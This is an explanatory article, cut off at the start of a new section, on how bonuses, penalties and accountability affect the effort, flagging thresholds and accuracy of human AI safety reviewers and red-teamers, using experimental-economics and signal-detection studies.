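# How incentives affect the effort and accuracy of human safety reviewers and red-teamers

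## What safety reviewers and red-teamers do, and what it means to raise the stakes

Companies that develop AI systems rely on people for two kinds of safety work. A safety reviewer judges whether outputs, code or reports contain a safety flaw. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail, so that the developer can fix the failure before it does harm. Both jobs are repetitive, and much of the effort is invisible to an employer, because a reviewer who skims can hand in the same form as one who checked every line. An obvious way to try to get better work is therefore to raise the stakes, which means making more depend on the result.

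Raising the stakes might make people work harder, but it might also just make them flag more, look in different places, or do worse under the pressure. Few experiments have tested this on AI safety work, so much of the evidence comes from experimental economics, visual inspection (such as airport screeners searching X-ray images of luggage) and financial auditing.

"Stakes" means what the reviewer or red-teamer personally gains or loses from the result, in money, reputation or liability. It doesn't include the harm a flaw could do to the public, which can be enormous even when the person looking for the flaw earns the same hourly wage whatever happens.

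### The two jobs

One kind of safety reviewer checks AI-written answers for false claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and showed them single sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini model. The study's sample sentence, from an answer about why lakes turn green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. For each sentence, the rater searches the web to check every factual claim, then picks a label such as "accurate", "unsupported" or "inaccurate". In the first round, 475 people worked through a pool of 1,918 sentences without help, and their individual ratings were right only 75.1% of the time.

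Reviewers often have an AI tool to help them too, and they risk over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's judgement when it is wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information. Explanations written by a language model made them faster, but also led them to rely on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones.

The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in wargames, with red standing for the Soviet Union, and the term later spread to cybersecurity (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). For AI systems, red-teaming usually means trying to provoke a model into saying or doing something it should not. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but how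 to carry it out was still unclear when the Act won final approval (Rehse, Valet and Walter, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*).

Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, describes a simplified version of red-teaming. In two online experiments, 1,075 people tried to get harassing text out of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with loose guardrails. Each person had three chats and could use any topic or tactic. An automatic classifier scored every reply for harassment on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score appeared on the screen immediately. Under the simplest pay rule, the bonus for each chat rose in proportion to the highest harassment score in that chat.

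For incentives, the most important difference between the fact-checker and the red-teamer is who decides where to look. The fact-checker must give a verdict on each of a fixed set of items. The red-teamer chooses the topic, the tactic and when to give up on a line of attack. In Walter's design, only the best find in each chat counts, so a red-teamer can fail nine times without penalty, whereas every wrong verdict lowers a fact-checker's accuracy. But instructions can limit the red-teamer's freedom. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that some instructions invited red-teamers to look for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single risk area. They argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can surface.

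### Catches, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's results fit in a small table. Suppose someone checks 200 answers, of which 20 contain a false claim. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | 14 (catches) | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound answer | 18 (false alarms) | 162 (correct passes) | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

A catch is a flaw that the reviewer flags, a miss is a flaw that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer flags. The flaw rate is the share of items under review that contain a flaw, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The catch rate is the share of flaws that the reviewer flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 18 out of 180, or 10%.

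The table comes from signal detection theory, a framework for judgements about whether something is present in noisy evidence. Writers who use the theory call catches "hits", as in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for the full table. The reviewer above is right 176 times out of 200, which is 88%. A reviewer who passed everything unread would be right 180 times, which is 90%, and would catch nothing. Even two reviewers with equal accuracy may differ in how much suspicion they need before they flag an item, a problem that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises for people who work with AI advice. (That flagging threshold, and the separate ability to tell flawed items from sound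 ones, both have standard measures.)

Someone has to know the right answers to fill in the table. Jain and colleagues had three specially trained raters judge each sentence and used the majority verdict. The right answer is harder to establish for other kinds of flaw. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose provider defines fairness as meeting minimum selection rates it has set for minority groups. It is unclear whether the person overseeing the system for an employer must accept that standard, so it is also unclear what would count as a miss.

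There is no such table for a red-teamer, because nobody knows how many ways a language model can fail. Without that total, researchers cannot calculate a catch rate. They can count the successful attacks, score their severity, or measure how much they differ from one another, but they can count missed failures only if the organisers planted known ones beforehand.

### How an organisation can raise the stakes

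In many arrangements, a single result has little effect on what a reviewer or red-teamer gains or loses. For example, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that Anthropic, in its early red-teaming, asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations, whether or not the AI misbehaved. About 50 of the 324 workers still produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and many said they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful, so payment for results is not the only thing that motivates people. Feffer and colleagues found that rewards elsewhere range from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety, and Gillespie and colleagues note that some outside experts receive API credits, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money.

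The most direct way to raise the stakes is to pay a bonus for each catch. Under Walter's pay rule, the bonus is larger the more harassing the reply. In a follow-up study, Jain and colleagues tied the bonus less closely to catches. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate, so a correct pass counted as much as a catch. Other schemes pay larger bonuses on cases where people's own judgement should add the most. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a scheme of this kind reduced over-reliance, but participants found the work more taxing and completed fewer tasks.

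Another approach is to penalize reviewers for each error they miss. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an unusually explicit example, in which the instructions set a penalty of 3 minutes for looking something up and 10 hours for letting an error through. The reviewer in that test was an AI model, so its behaviour doesn't show what people would do, but the same rule could fairly easily be applied to people.

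Personal accountability can raise the stakes without payment. The reviewer may sign the verdict, have to defend it to somebody, or be legally responsible for it if things go wrong. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the people who oversee an AI system for the organisation using it seem to be responsible for monitoring its accuracy against what the provider promised.

Another way to raise the stakes is to tell people that the flaws are serious, without changing the rewards. Jain and colleagues told every rater, in a short tutorial passage, that false AI outputs could lead users into unsafe decisions. Because every rater read the passage, the experiment cannot show whether it helped. What people are told about rewards also matters, because a bonus cannot change their behaviour if they don't know about it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking an AI assistant's answers,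 told one group that useful checking could earn them £6 and a place in a pool of "super-contributors", and did not tell another group about these rewards.

Finally, the organisation can raise the stakes by using more serious flaws. A researcher might give one group of reviewers answers with wrong dates and another group answers with wrong drug doses, then compare the catch rates. This is the least clean of these methods because it changes the items themselves, and some serious flaws are much easier to spot than others. Almost any reader who knows a little chemistry will notice an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, but a dose with a misplaced decimal point is just as dangerous and looks like any other number. If reviewers catch more of the serious flaws, they may have cared more, or the flaws may have been easier to see. If they catch fewer, that does not prove they cared less.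 The same problem arises when red-teamers' target changes from insults to weapon-making instructions, since the developer may have guarded the second far more heavily. Changing the seriousness of the flaws therefore does not isolate the effect of incentives unless the researcher has an independent way to match the two sets for how hard they are to spot.

### Four responses, and the meaning of difficulty

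People can respond to higher stakes in four ways, and nothing stops them from doing several at once.

- They put in more effort, meaning more time, more attention or more checking steps.
- They lower their flagging threshold, so that they need less suspicion before they flag an item, and false alarms tend to rise along with catches.
- They search differently, which for a red-teamer means other topics and tactics, and for a reviewer at most a different choice of what to read closely.
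- They perform better or worse at the same effort, for instance because pressure distracts them or because a clearer idea of what matters helps them.

Let P(e, s) be the chance that someone with skill s who puts in effort e catches a particular flaw. One flaw is more difficult to catch than another if P is lower at the same e and s. Difficulty can't be judged just by how few people succeed, as it is in everyday speech, because few people also succeed at an easy task when nobody tries. Higher stakes may raise e and leave the function P unchanged, in which case the chance of catching the flaw changes only because effort does. They may also change P itself, so that the same effort gives a different chance of catching the flaw.

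*Counting the Bandages* shows such a curve for an AI reviewer, whose effort is easy to count. The reviewer caught 0% of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Drafts with better-hidden errors would presumably give a lower curve. Researchers can't draw the curve as precisely for people, because they can only partly observe effort. They can record how long someone spent on an item or how many messages they sent, but, as Walter concedes about his own participants, these are proxies for cognitive effort, which can't be measured directly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw language-model explanations worked faster and missed more wrong answers. The lower catch rate could mean that the explanations made the errors harder to see or that people stopped looking sooner.

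When raising the stakes changes the results, we need to work out which response produced the change. The bonus study by Jain and colleagues, for example, covered 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Among raters who worked without AI help, the bonus raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, which were also harder for people, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .049).

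Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the money improved performance on harder examples, and they may be right. But the AI got about two-fifths of the 280 sentences wrong. Since raters gained nearly six points on those but very little overall, their accuracy on the rest must have slipped by about a point. That slip is small enough to be noise. It would also fit a bonus that simply made raters readier to answer "inaccurate", if the AI's errors were mostly false sentences it had marked as accurate. Raters would then do better on those sentences and slightly worse on true sentences elsewhere. Either more careful checking of hard sentences or a lower threshold for flagging could have produced these accuracy figures.

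## When higher stakes produce more effort, and when effort produces accuracy

A bonus can make a reviewer more accurate through extra effort only if it makes them work harder and the harder work turns up flaws they would otherwise have missed. Either condition can fail on its own. A conscientious reviewer may already be working as hard as they can, so a bonus would not increase their effort. A reviewer who can't read Finnish can go through a Finnish document three times instead of once and still miss a mistake in it.

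### How long a paid reviewer keeps looking

A simple model connects the two steps. Suppose an answer contains one flaw. After t minutes of checking, the chance that the reviewer has caught it is

c(t) = m(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The ceiling, m, is the chance of catching the flaw with unlimited time, and it is higher for more skilled reviewers. τ (tau) measures how slowly a reviewer approaches that ceiling. The reviewer reaches about 63% of it after τ minutes and 86% after twice as long. The early minutes raise the chance of catching the flaw the most, because people usually try the most promising checks first.

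Now let R be the reward for a certain catch, so that a 50% chance of a catch is worth half of R, and let w be the value of a minute of the reviewer's time. The reviewer keeps going until another minute costs more than it adds to the expected reward. That happens at

t = τ ln(Rm / wτ)

and the catch rate at that point is m − wτ/R.

Take a reviewer with a ceiling of 0.7 and a τ of 10 minutes, whose time is worth $0.50 a minute, and offer $30 for a certain catch. The first minute of checking adds about $2.00 to the expected reward and costs 50 cents, so it's well worth it. The fifteenth adds 49 cents. The reviewer therefore stops after about 14 minutes, with a 53% chance of having caught the flaw. Larger rewards have these effects:

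| Reward for a certain catch | Minutes spent | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 14 | 53% |
| $90 | 25 | 64% |
| $300 | 37 | 68% |
| $900 | 48 | 69% |

Each tripling of the reward adds 11 minutes of work. The first tripling raises the catch rate by 11 percentage points, but going from $300 to $900 raises it by only one, and no reward raises it above 70%. If the reward is below about $7, the reviewer doesn't check at all, because even the first moments of looking aren't worth their time.

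Training reviewers or improving their tools can raise the catch rate more than higher pay does. If training raises the ceiling from 0.7 to 0.9, the $30 reviewer works for 17 minutes and catches 73%, which is more than the untrained reviewer would catch at any pay. If a better search tool halves τ, the $30 reviewer catches 62% and stops after less than 11 minutes. In that case the catch rate rises while the time spent falls, so time alone is a poor guide to how well the reviewer is checking.

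The model is crude. It assumes reviewers know their own m and τ, which they don't. It leaves out false alarms, so it can't represent someone who collects the reward by flagging everything. It also treats the stated reward as the reviewer's only reason to work, which is a problem when the reward is small.

### Small payments

People sometimes work less when offered a bigger reward, which never happens in the model. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave Israeli university students 50 questions like those in IQ tests. All the students received a flat fee for taking part. One group got no bonus, and the other three got a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents), one shekel, or three shekels for each correct answer. The students with no bonus answered about 28 questions correctly, those with the smallest bonus about 23, and those in each of the two better-paid groups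 about 34.

The same two economists also studied high-school students who collected for charity door to door. Students paid 1% of what they raised brought in less than unpaid students, and even those paid 10% raised less than the unpaid group.

One explanation is that people have their own reasons for doing a job well, and a token payment changes how they see the job. A reviewer might spend 14 minutes on an answer because the work seems important. If the employer then offers $2 per catch, the reviewer may start to think of it as a $2 job, and in the model $2 is too little to motivate any checking. This matters for AI safety work because some of the people doing it, including many of Anthropic's early red-teamers, already care about the result.

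Still, the evidence does not show that small bonuses usually backfire. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people on no performance pay, low pay or high pay. The most common finding was that incentives made no difference to average performance. When pay did change average behaviour, the change mostly came from introducing performance pay where there had been none. Multiplying a modest payment by 2, 4 or even 20 was more likely to have no effect. Camerer and Hogarth gathered the studies informally, from those they knew about and a search of four economics journals, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

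Some of the studies measured effort directly instead of inferring it from results. Kahneman and Peavler (1969) had people learn digit-noun pairs from an audiotape, with either one or five cents at stake for each noun. People's pupils widened slightly more when the experimenters announced the higher amount, a sign of mental effort that is hard to fake. They remembered 55% of the five-cent nouns and 18% of the one-cent nouns. The higher stakes increased effort, and the extra effort improved accuracy because memorising a word mostly takes attention.

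### Skill as a limit on effort

Many tasks require know-how as well as attention. Camerer and Hogarth treat effort as labour, and the skills, rules of thumb and methods that someone brings to a task as capital. Each task has its own production requirements, the kinds of capital needed to do it well. Higher pay increases effort at once, but it can't supply missing capital within an hour-long session, because know-how takes days or years to build up. Pay may still lead people to acquire skills over a career.

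In an auditing experiment by Libby and Lipe (1992), which Camerer and Hogarth describe, incentives led participants to work longer, but the extra work helped a lot with recall and hardly at all with recognition. Participants studied 28 internal controls that an accountant might look for in a firm, such as a rule that spoiled cheques must be mutilated and kept on file. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five performers, and worked about three minutes longer. When participants had to recall the controls from memory, the incentive group averaged 12.0 and the flat-fee group 9.8. When they only had to recognise the controls on a new list that included some false ones, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

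Safety review includes both kinds of task. A reviewer with a blank comment box has to think of everything that could be wrong with an answer, whereas one with a checklist only has to recognise the problems on the list. If Libby and Lipe's result holds for safety review, a bonus should help the reviewer with the blank box more.

Skill also determines who benefits from extra effort. In a study by Awasthi and Pratt (1990), paying people $2.42 per correct answer raised the time they spent on judgement problems from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, but the share who made errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored well on a test of "perceptual differentiation", that share fell from 44% to 21%, so the others presumably gained little accuracy from the extra time.

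Extra effort can even lower accuracy if people put it into the wrong thing. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those earning 10 cents per correct prediction were more inclined to trust their own judgement, and got 63%. It's easy to imagine a well-paid reviewer doing the same with a dull but reliable checklist. (Pressure can also spoil performance directly, but that is a different mechanism.)

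The payments in these experiments were tiny, though, and people might do much better if the money mattered to them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using short problems that most people get wrong. In one, participants estimate how likely it is that a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given that 1% of women her age have it, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 7.8%, but people usually guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other problems involved testing a logical rule, estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number, and answering arithmetic questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

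Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions about a different type of problem for a bonus. Enke and colleagues randomly assigned each session to a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130), which was more than the median student earned in a month. To receive the bonus, a student had to correctly answer whichever of the two bonus questions was picked at random.

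The students took about 40% longer on each question when the large bonus was available. Response times were almost identical with the small bonus and with none, although that comparison is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first.

The large bonus barely improved accuracy. In five of the six tasks, the error rate was not statistically different from the rate with the small bonus, and between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong. The data rule out gains of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, so accuracy may have improved moderately on some of them. Only the trick arithmetic questions showed a statistically significant gain, of about 0.2 standard deviations.

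The average payouts give a rough check on this. Excluding the show-up fee, students in the small-bonus sessions earned 32 of a possible 130 shillings (25%), and those in the large-bonus sessions earned 3,402 of a possible 13,000 (26%). Multiplying the stakes by a hundred therefore produced between one and two extra correct answers per hundred.

Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students with training in experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected much larger gains, with performance improving on average by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. Enke and colleagues favor the explanation that many of the students who were tested lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that spending longer on it didn't help them find one. Within each bonus group, the students who took longer did hardly any better than the rest.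 The trick arithmetic also fits this explanation, since most people can work out the right answer once they doubt their first one.

Safety reviews differ from the puzzles in that the students had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a fact-checker can often settle a question by looking something up, which takes effort more than insight. Still, the contrast between the tasks suggests where high stakes should help. A bonus may well get a reviewer to notice that an answer gives two different dates for the same event, but it's much less likely to help a code reviewer who has never heard of race conditions (bugs that depend on which of two processes finishes first) to spot one.

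### Bonuses for people who check AI answers

The most direct evidence about AI safety work comes from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which a bonus doubled a rater's pay for the hour if at least 80% of their ratings were right. As with the Nairobi students, the bonus seems to have led raters to spend more time without making them much more accurate. The increase in time per sentence was about the same whether raters worked alone or had AI help. Unassisted raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it (p = .302).

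The bonus may still have had an effect. The standard error Jain and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from about 3 percentage points worse to about 8 points better, so this experiment can't exclude a gain of five points, which would be well worth having.

The extra time is also hard to interpret. Raters received the same hourly pay however many sentences they finished, and the instructions already told them to put quality ahead of quantity. They therefore had little to lose by spending an extra minute on a sentence, and may already have been working about as carefully as they could before the bonus was offered. The bonus rule also gave many of them a reason to rate fewer sentences. A rater who is right 68% of the time has a nearly two in five chance of getting at least 80% right after the minimum of six ratings, but less than a one in ten chance after 36, which is about the average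 number completed in that round. A rater who worked this out could improve their odds just by slowing down. There's no evidence that anyone did this, but a longer time per sentence doesn't prove that raters were checking harder.

Jain and colleagues also tested the bonus on raters with two kinds of AI help. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out as evidence were 73.3% accurate without a bonus and 72.4% accurate with one (p = .749). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were 69.8% accurate without a bonus and slightly less accurate with one (p = .541). The bonus also did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Even when both groups could earn the bonus, raters who saw the AI's verdicts did significantly worse than raters without help on sentences that the AI had got wrong. Jain and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research, in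 which larger rewards had reduced over-reliance.

The timing of the groups weakens some of these comparisons. The unassisted bonus group worked at the same time as the unassisted group without a bonus, so timing doesn't affect the main comparison of 67.3% with 68.9%. The two assisted bonus groups worked a week later than the groups they are compared with. Different raters may have been available that week, and some may have had more practice at fact-checking. Practice matters a good deal, since unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences was 74.1% in a later round. But extra practice would have made the bonus groups look better, and they didn't. The delay makes the assisted results less certain, but it doesn't obviously hide a benefit.

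Jain and colleagues also conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of AI help. Without a bonus, raters who saw the evidence beat unassisted raters by 6.0 points, which was statistically significant. With a bonus, the gap was 3.5 points, which wasn't. But the true benefit may be the same in both cases, because the difference between the two gaps is well within what chance would produce, judging by the reported standard errors.

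The bonus's only encouraging result was a gain of nearly six points on sentences the AI had got wrong. The gain was only just statistically significant, and it was one of eight tests in this part of the study, so it needs repeating. If it holds up and came from better checking, it would suggest that those sentences were hard because they took more checking than most raters bothered to do, not because raters lacked the skill.

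*Confirmation bias* describes another test, in which 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine or the invented language Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone could earn a £6 bonus on top of about £18 in basic pay, but only half knew about the bonus. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in the probability they assigned to the correct answer, or in how far they moved towards the AI's answer.

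We can learn little from this about the effect of paying people to be accurate, because the bonus didn't depend on their accuracy. To earn it, a participant had to question the AI so skilfully that GPT-3.5, when it imitated their approach on 72 other questions, raised its score from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody managed it, although one person's conversations took the score to 84.9%. Participants couldn't tell whether a given message brought them closer to the bonus. The test was also small. With four answers each from about 96 people per group, it would more often than not miss a true difference in accuracy of less than about six percentage points. The researchers report that people took about seven minutes a question overall, but don't compare the two groups' times, so it isn't clear whether knowing about the bonus made anyone try harder.

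A second experiment in the same paper offered money for accuracy. Freelancers researched 48 questions online after reading an answer from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, that was right 75% of the time. The first wave of 67 freelancers received $17.50 for each completed question. The second wave of 39 also got a $15 bonus for almost every question they answered correctly. Accuracy was 74% in both waves among those who saw only the AI's answer. Among those who also got research suggestions from the AI, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second. The researchers didn't assign people to waves at random, and they changed the instructions when they added the bonus, so even this small rise may have nothing to do with the bonus.

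The model gives a reason to expect this bonus to have little effect. A freelancer who copied the AI's answer would be right three-quarters of the time and collect an average of $11.25 a question. Researching carefully enough to be right 90% of the time would raise that to $13.50, an extra $2.25 for about 20 minutes of work. The bonus was generous, but very little of it depended on catching the AI's mistakes. An employer who wants reviewers to find errors has to look at how much more a careful reviewer earns than a lazy one, which can be a small fraction of the advertised reward.

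### When accuracy stays the same

The reviewers may have responded to the money even though these accuracy figures are flat. In the Nairobi experiment, the students with a month's income at stake thought for 40% longer, but a record of only their answers would not have shown this.

The same thing happens in the model whenever a reviewer is already near the ceiling. Raising the reward from $300 to $900 makes the reviewer work 11 minutes longer and raises the catch rate from 68.3% to 69.4%. A study would need roughly 27,000 judgements at each reward level to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Almost any real experiment would therefore report no significant effect on accuracy, even though the reviewers worked 30% longer.

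Lack of skill can limit how much effort improves accuracy, and so can lack of evidence, which affects experts as well as novices. If an answer claims that a company's internal tests found no problems, but the company never published the tests, reviewers can't verify the claim by searching. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* came close to this situation. Participants couldn't consult outside sources, so they could only question GPT-3.5 and hope that it would contradict itself. It sometimes did, but participants were right 71% of the time overall, less often than GPT-3.5 was when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

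In the second experiment people could search the web, so lack of evidence was less of a problem. Ten extra participants answered the same questions using web searches, without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The information was evidently available to someone who knew how to find and use it. Most people in the main study became more confident in the AI's answer as they researched, even when it was wrong, and this also happened in the wave with the accuracy bonus. More research of the same kind could have made matters worse for them.

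An employer who sees flat accuracy after raising the bonus therefore needs to know whether effort rose. If it didn't, the bonus may have been too small, too remote from the work, or offered to people who were already doing their best. If effort did rise, paying still more is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on training or better evidence. In the study by Jain and colleagues, doubling an hour's pay for accurate work was associated with a gain in accuracy of 1.6 percentage points among unassisted raters, compared with 6.0 points for showing raters the AI's evidence at no extra pay.

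## How penalties for misses change the threshold for flagging

A reviewer can catch more flaws without checking harder, by flagging doubtful items that they used to pass. A penalty for misses gives them a reason to do this. In an extreme case, a reviewer who loses $50 for each missed flaw and nothing for a false alarm can avoid every penalty by flagging every item without reading any of them.

Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish a change in the threshold for flagging from better checking, because it has separate measures for the ability to spot flaws and the readiness to flag them.

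### Suspicion, sensitivity and the threshold

We can place a reviewer's suspicion of an answer on a scale. Flawed answers usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but a true claim can look odd and a false one can sound authoritative. The standard version of the theory therefore assumes that suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound answers and another, higher on the scale, for flawed ones.

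The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, or d′. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer does no better than chance. If d′ is 2, a randomly chosen flawed item will look more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one about 92% of the time.

The flagging threshold is a point on the same scale. Because the curves overlap, no threshold catches every flaw without false alarms. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′.

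Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but researchers can work out d′ from the reviewer's results. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the usual formula:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer like the one in the table near the start, who catches 70% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound items, has a d′ of about 1.8. More careful checking should raise d′ by pushing the curves apart, whereas a penalty that only makes reviewers more nervous about passing items should move the threshold and leave d′ unchanged.

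### The best threshold

Suppose a reviewer reads an item and thinks there is a chance p that it's flawed. The expected penalty for passing it is p times the penalty for a miss, and the expected penalty for flagging it is (1 − p) times the penalty for a false alarm. The reviewer should flag the item if passing it has the higher expected penalty. If the two errors carry the same penalty, the reviewer should flag anything more likely than not to be flawed. If the penalty for a miss is nine times as large, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being flawed.

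The chance p depends on the flaw rate, q, and on how telling the reviewer's suspicion is. A likelihood ratio measures the second of these. A ratio of 5, for example, means that flawed items arouse this level of suspicion five times as often as sound items do. The reviewer should flag an item when its likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − q) / q] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The cost of a miss here is the difference between what the reviewer gets for a catch and for a miss. A $9 bonus for each catch therefore gives the same best threshold as a $9 penalty for each miss, which follows from the expected-reward equation in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. People may feel differently about the two schemes, though.

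Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, β is 9, so the reviewer needs fairly strong suspicion before flagging anything. If a miss costs nine times as much, β falls to 1. These are the results the reviewer should expect at the best threshold for each cost:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Flaws caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 sound items | Overall accuracy |
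|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 46 | 16 | 93% |
| 3 times as much | 67 | 55 | 91% |
| 9 times as much | 84 | 143 | 84% |
| 27 times as much | 94 | 293 | 70% |

When the penalty for a miss rises from equal to the penalty for a false alarm to nine times as large, the catch rate nearly doubles, although the reviewer has not learned anything or looked at any item for longer. The reviewer's sensitivity is 2 in every row, and only the threshold for flagging changes. An employer who tracked only catches would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made the reviewer much better at the task, while one who tracked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had made the reviewer worse.

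A higher catch rate alone therefore does not prove that the reviewer is trying harder or judging better. If the reviewer had caught 84 flaws and still raised only 16 false alarms, d′ would have risen to about 3.1, which would be good evidence that the reviewer had become better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

The top row of the table also shows a risk of paying for accuracy. A bonus like the one Jain and colleagues offered, which counts a correct pass as much as a catch, in effect penalizes misses and false alarms equally. With a flaw rate of 10%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is most accurate at a threshold that misses more than half of the flaws.

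### How far people move their thresholds

Most experiments on whether people respond to payoffs like this use simple perceptual tasks. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to say whether a familiar object was present in a cluttered scene. They varied how often the object appeared and how many points people gained or lost for detecting or missing it. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) report in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that the effective payoff schemes, "Airport" and "Gain", took away more points for a miss than for a false alarm and gave more for detecting the object than for correctly saying it was absent.

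In an experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues, people missed an object more often when it appeared less often, a well-known effect that *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also examines. Larger rewards for catching the object restored the catch rate. People learned the best strategy quickly, and a model of a searcher who maximizes expected reward accurately predicted how often they detected the object under every combination of frequency and payoff. Navalpakkam and colleagues conclude that organisations could use rewards to get whatever catch rate they want for rare but deadly targets, such as cancers in medical images.

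People's behaviour was optimal only when the researchers assumed that perceived rewards don't rise in proportion to actual ones. Nine points may not feel nine times as good as one. If a miss was penalised nine times as heavily as a false alarm but felt only three times as bad, a reviewer who responded perfectly to that feeling would catch 67 flaws in the example instead of 84. An employer sets the actual penalty, so people can be optimal in this sense and still catch far fewer flaws than the employer intended.

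Other studies have often found that people don't shift their threshold far enough, which Locke and Robinson call conservatism. They reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues in which people had to tell a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone as the low one. On a scale where 0 is neutral and negative values mean leaning towards answering "high", the best threshold was −0.4. Participants without anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, about a third of the way there. Those with these symptoms averaged 0.05, which means they leaned very slightly towards "low".

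Conservatism may partly reflect how little people lose by it. The two tones were so easy to tell apart (d′ was about 3.5) that on the clear tones, moving from the neutral threshold to the best one would have raised expected earnings by only about 1%. The participants who moved a third of the way already got more than half of that gain. (Some trials also used an ambiguous tone in between, where leaning towards "high" paid off more.)

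The same thing happens in the example of 1,000 items. Suppose the penalty for a miss rises from equal to the penalty for a false alarm to nine times as large, but the reviewer moves the threshold only halfway. They still avoid about 71% of the losses they would have avoided by moving it all the way. That's nearly good enough for the reviewer, but they catch 67 flaws instead of the 84 the employer hoped for.

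Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested a harder kind of search, in which people kept three possible targets in mind and at most one appeared. They ran several experiments with 36 online participants each. In one, the rarest target earned the most points (7), and in another every correct answer earned 2. Participants had to answer within a second to earn anything, and the points gave them entries in a £25 lottery. People found the rare target faster and missed it less often when it earned more, but they still missed it more often than the common targets.

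This comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomized experiment because it uses two separate groups and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues think the extra reward drew attention to the rare target in particular, so its effect may not have been to lower a general threshold. They also cite two earlier studies, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, that contradict the finding that rewards can make up for rarity.

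The laboratory evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Safety reviewers may also change their thresholds less than people in these experiments did, because they get less feedback. Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave people visual and auditory feedback on each trial. A safety reviewer who passes a flawed answer may never find out, which makes it hard to learn that their threshold is too high.

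### Making it harder to flag an error

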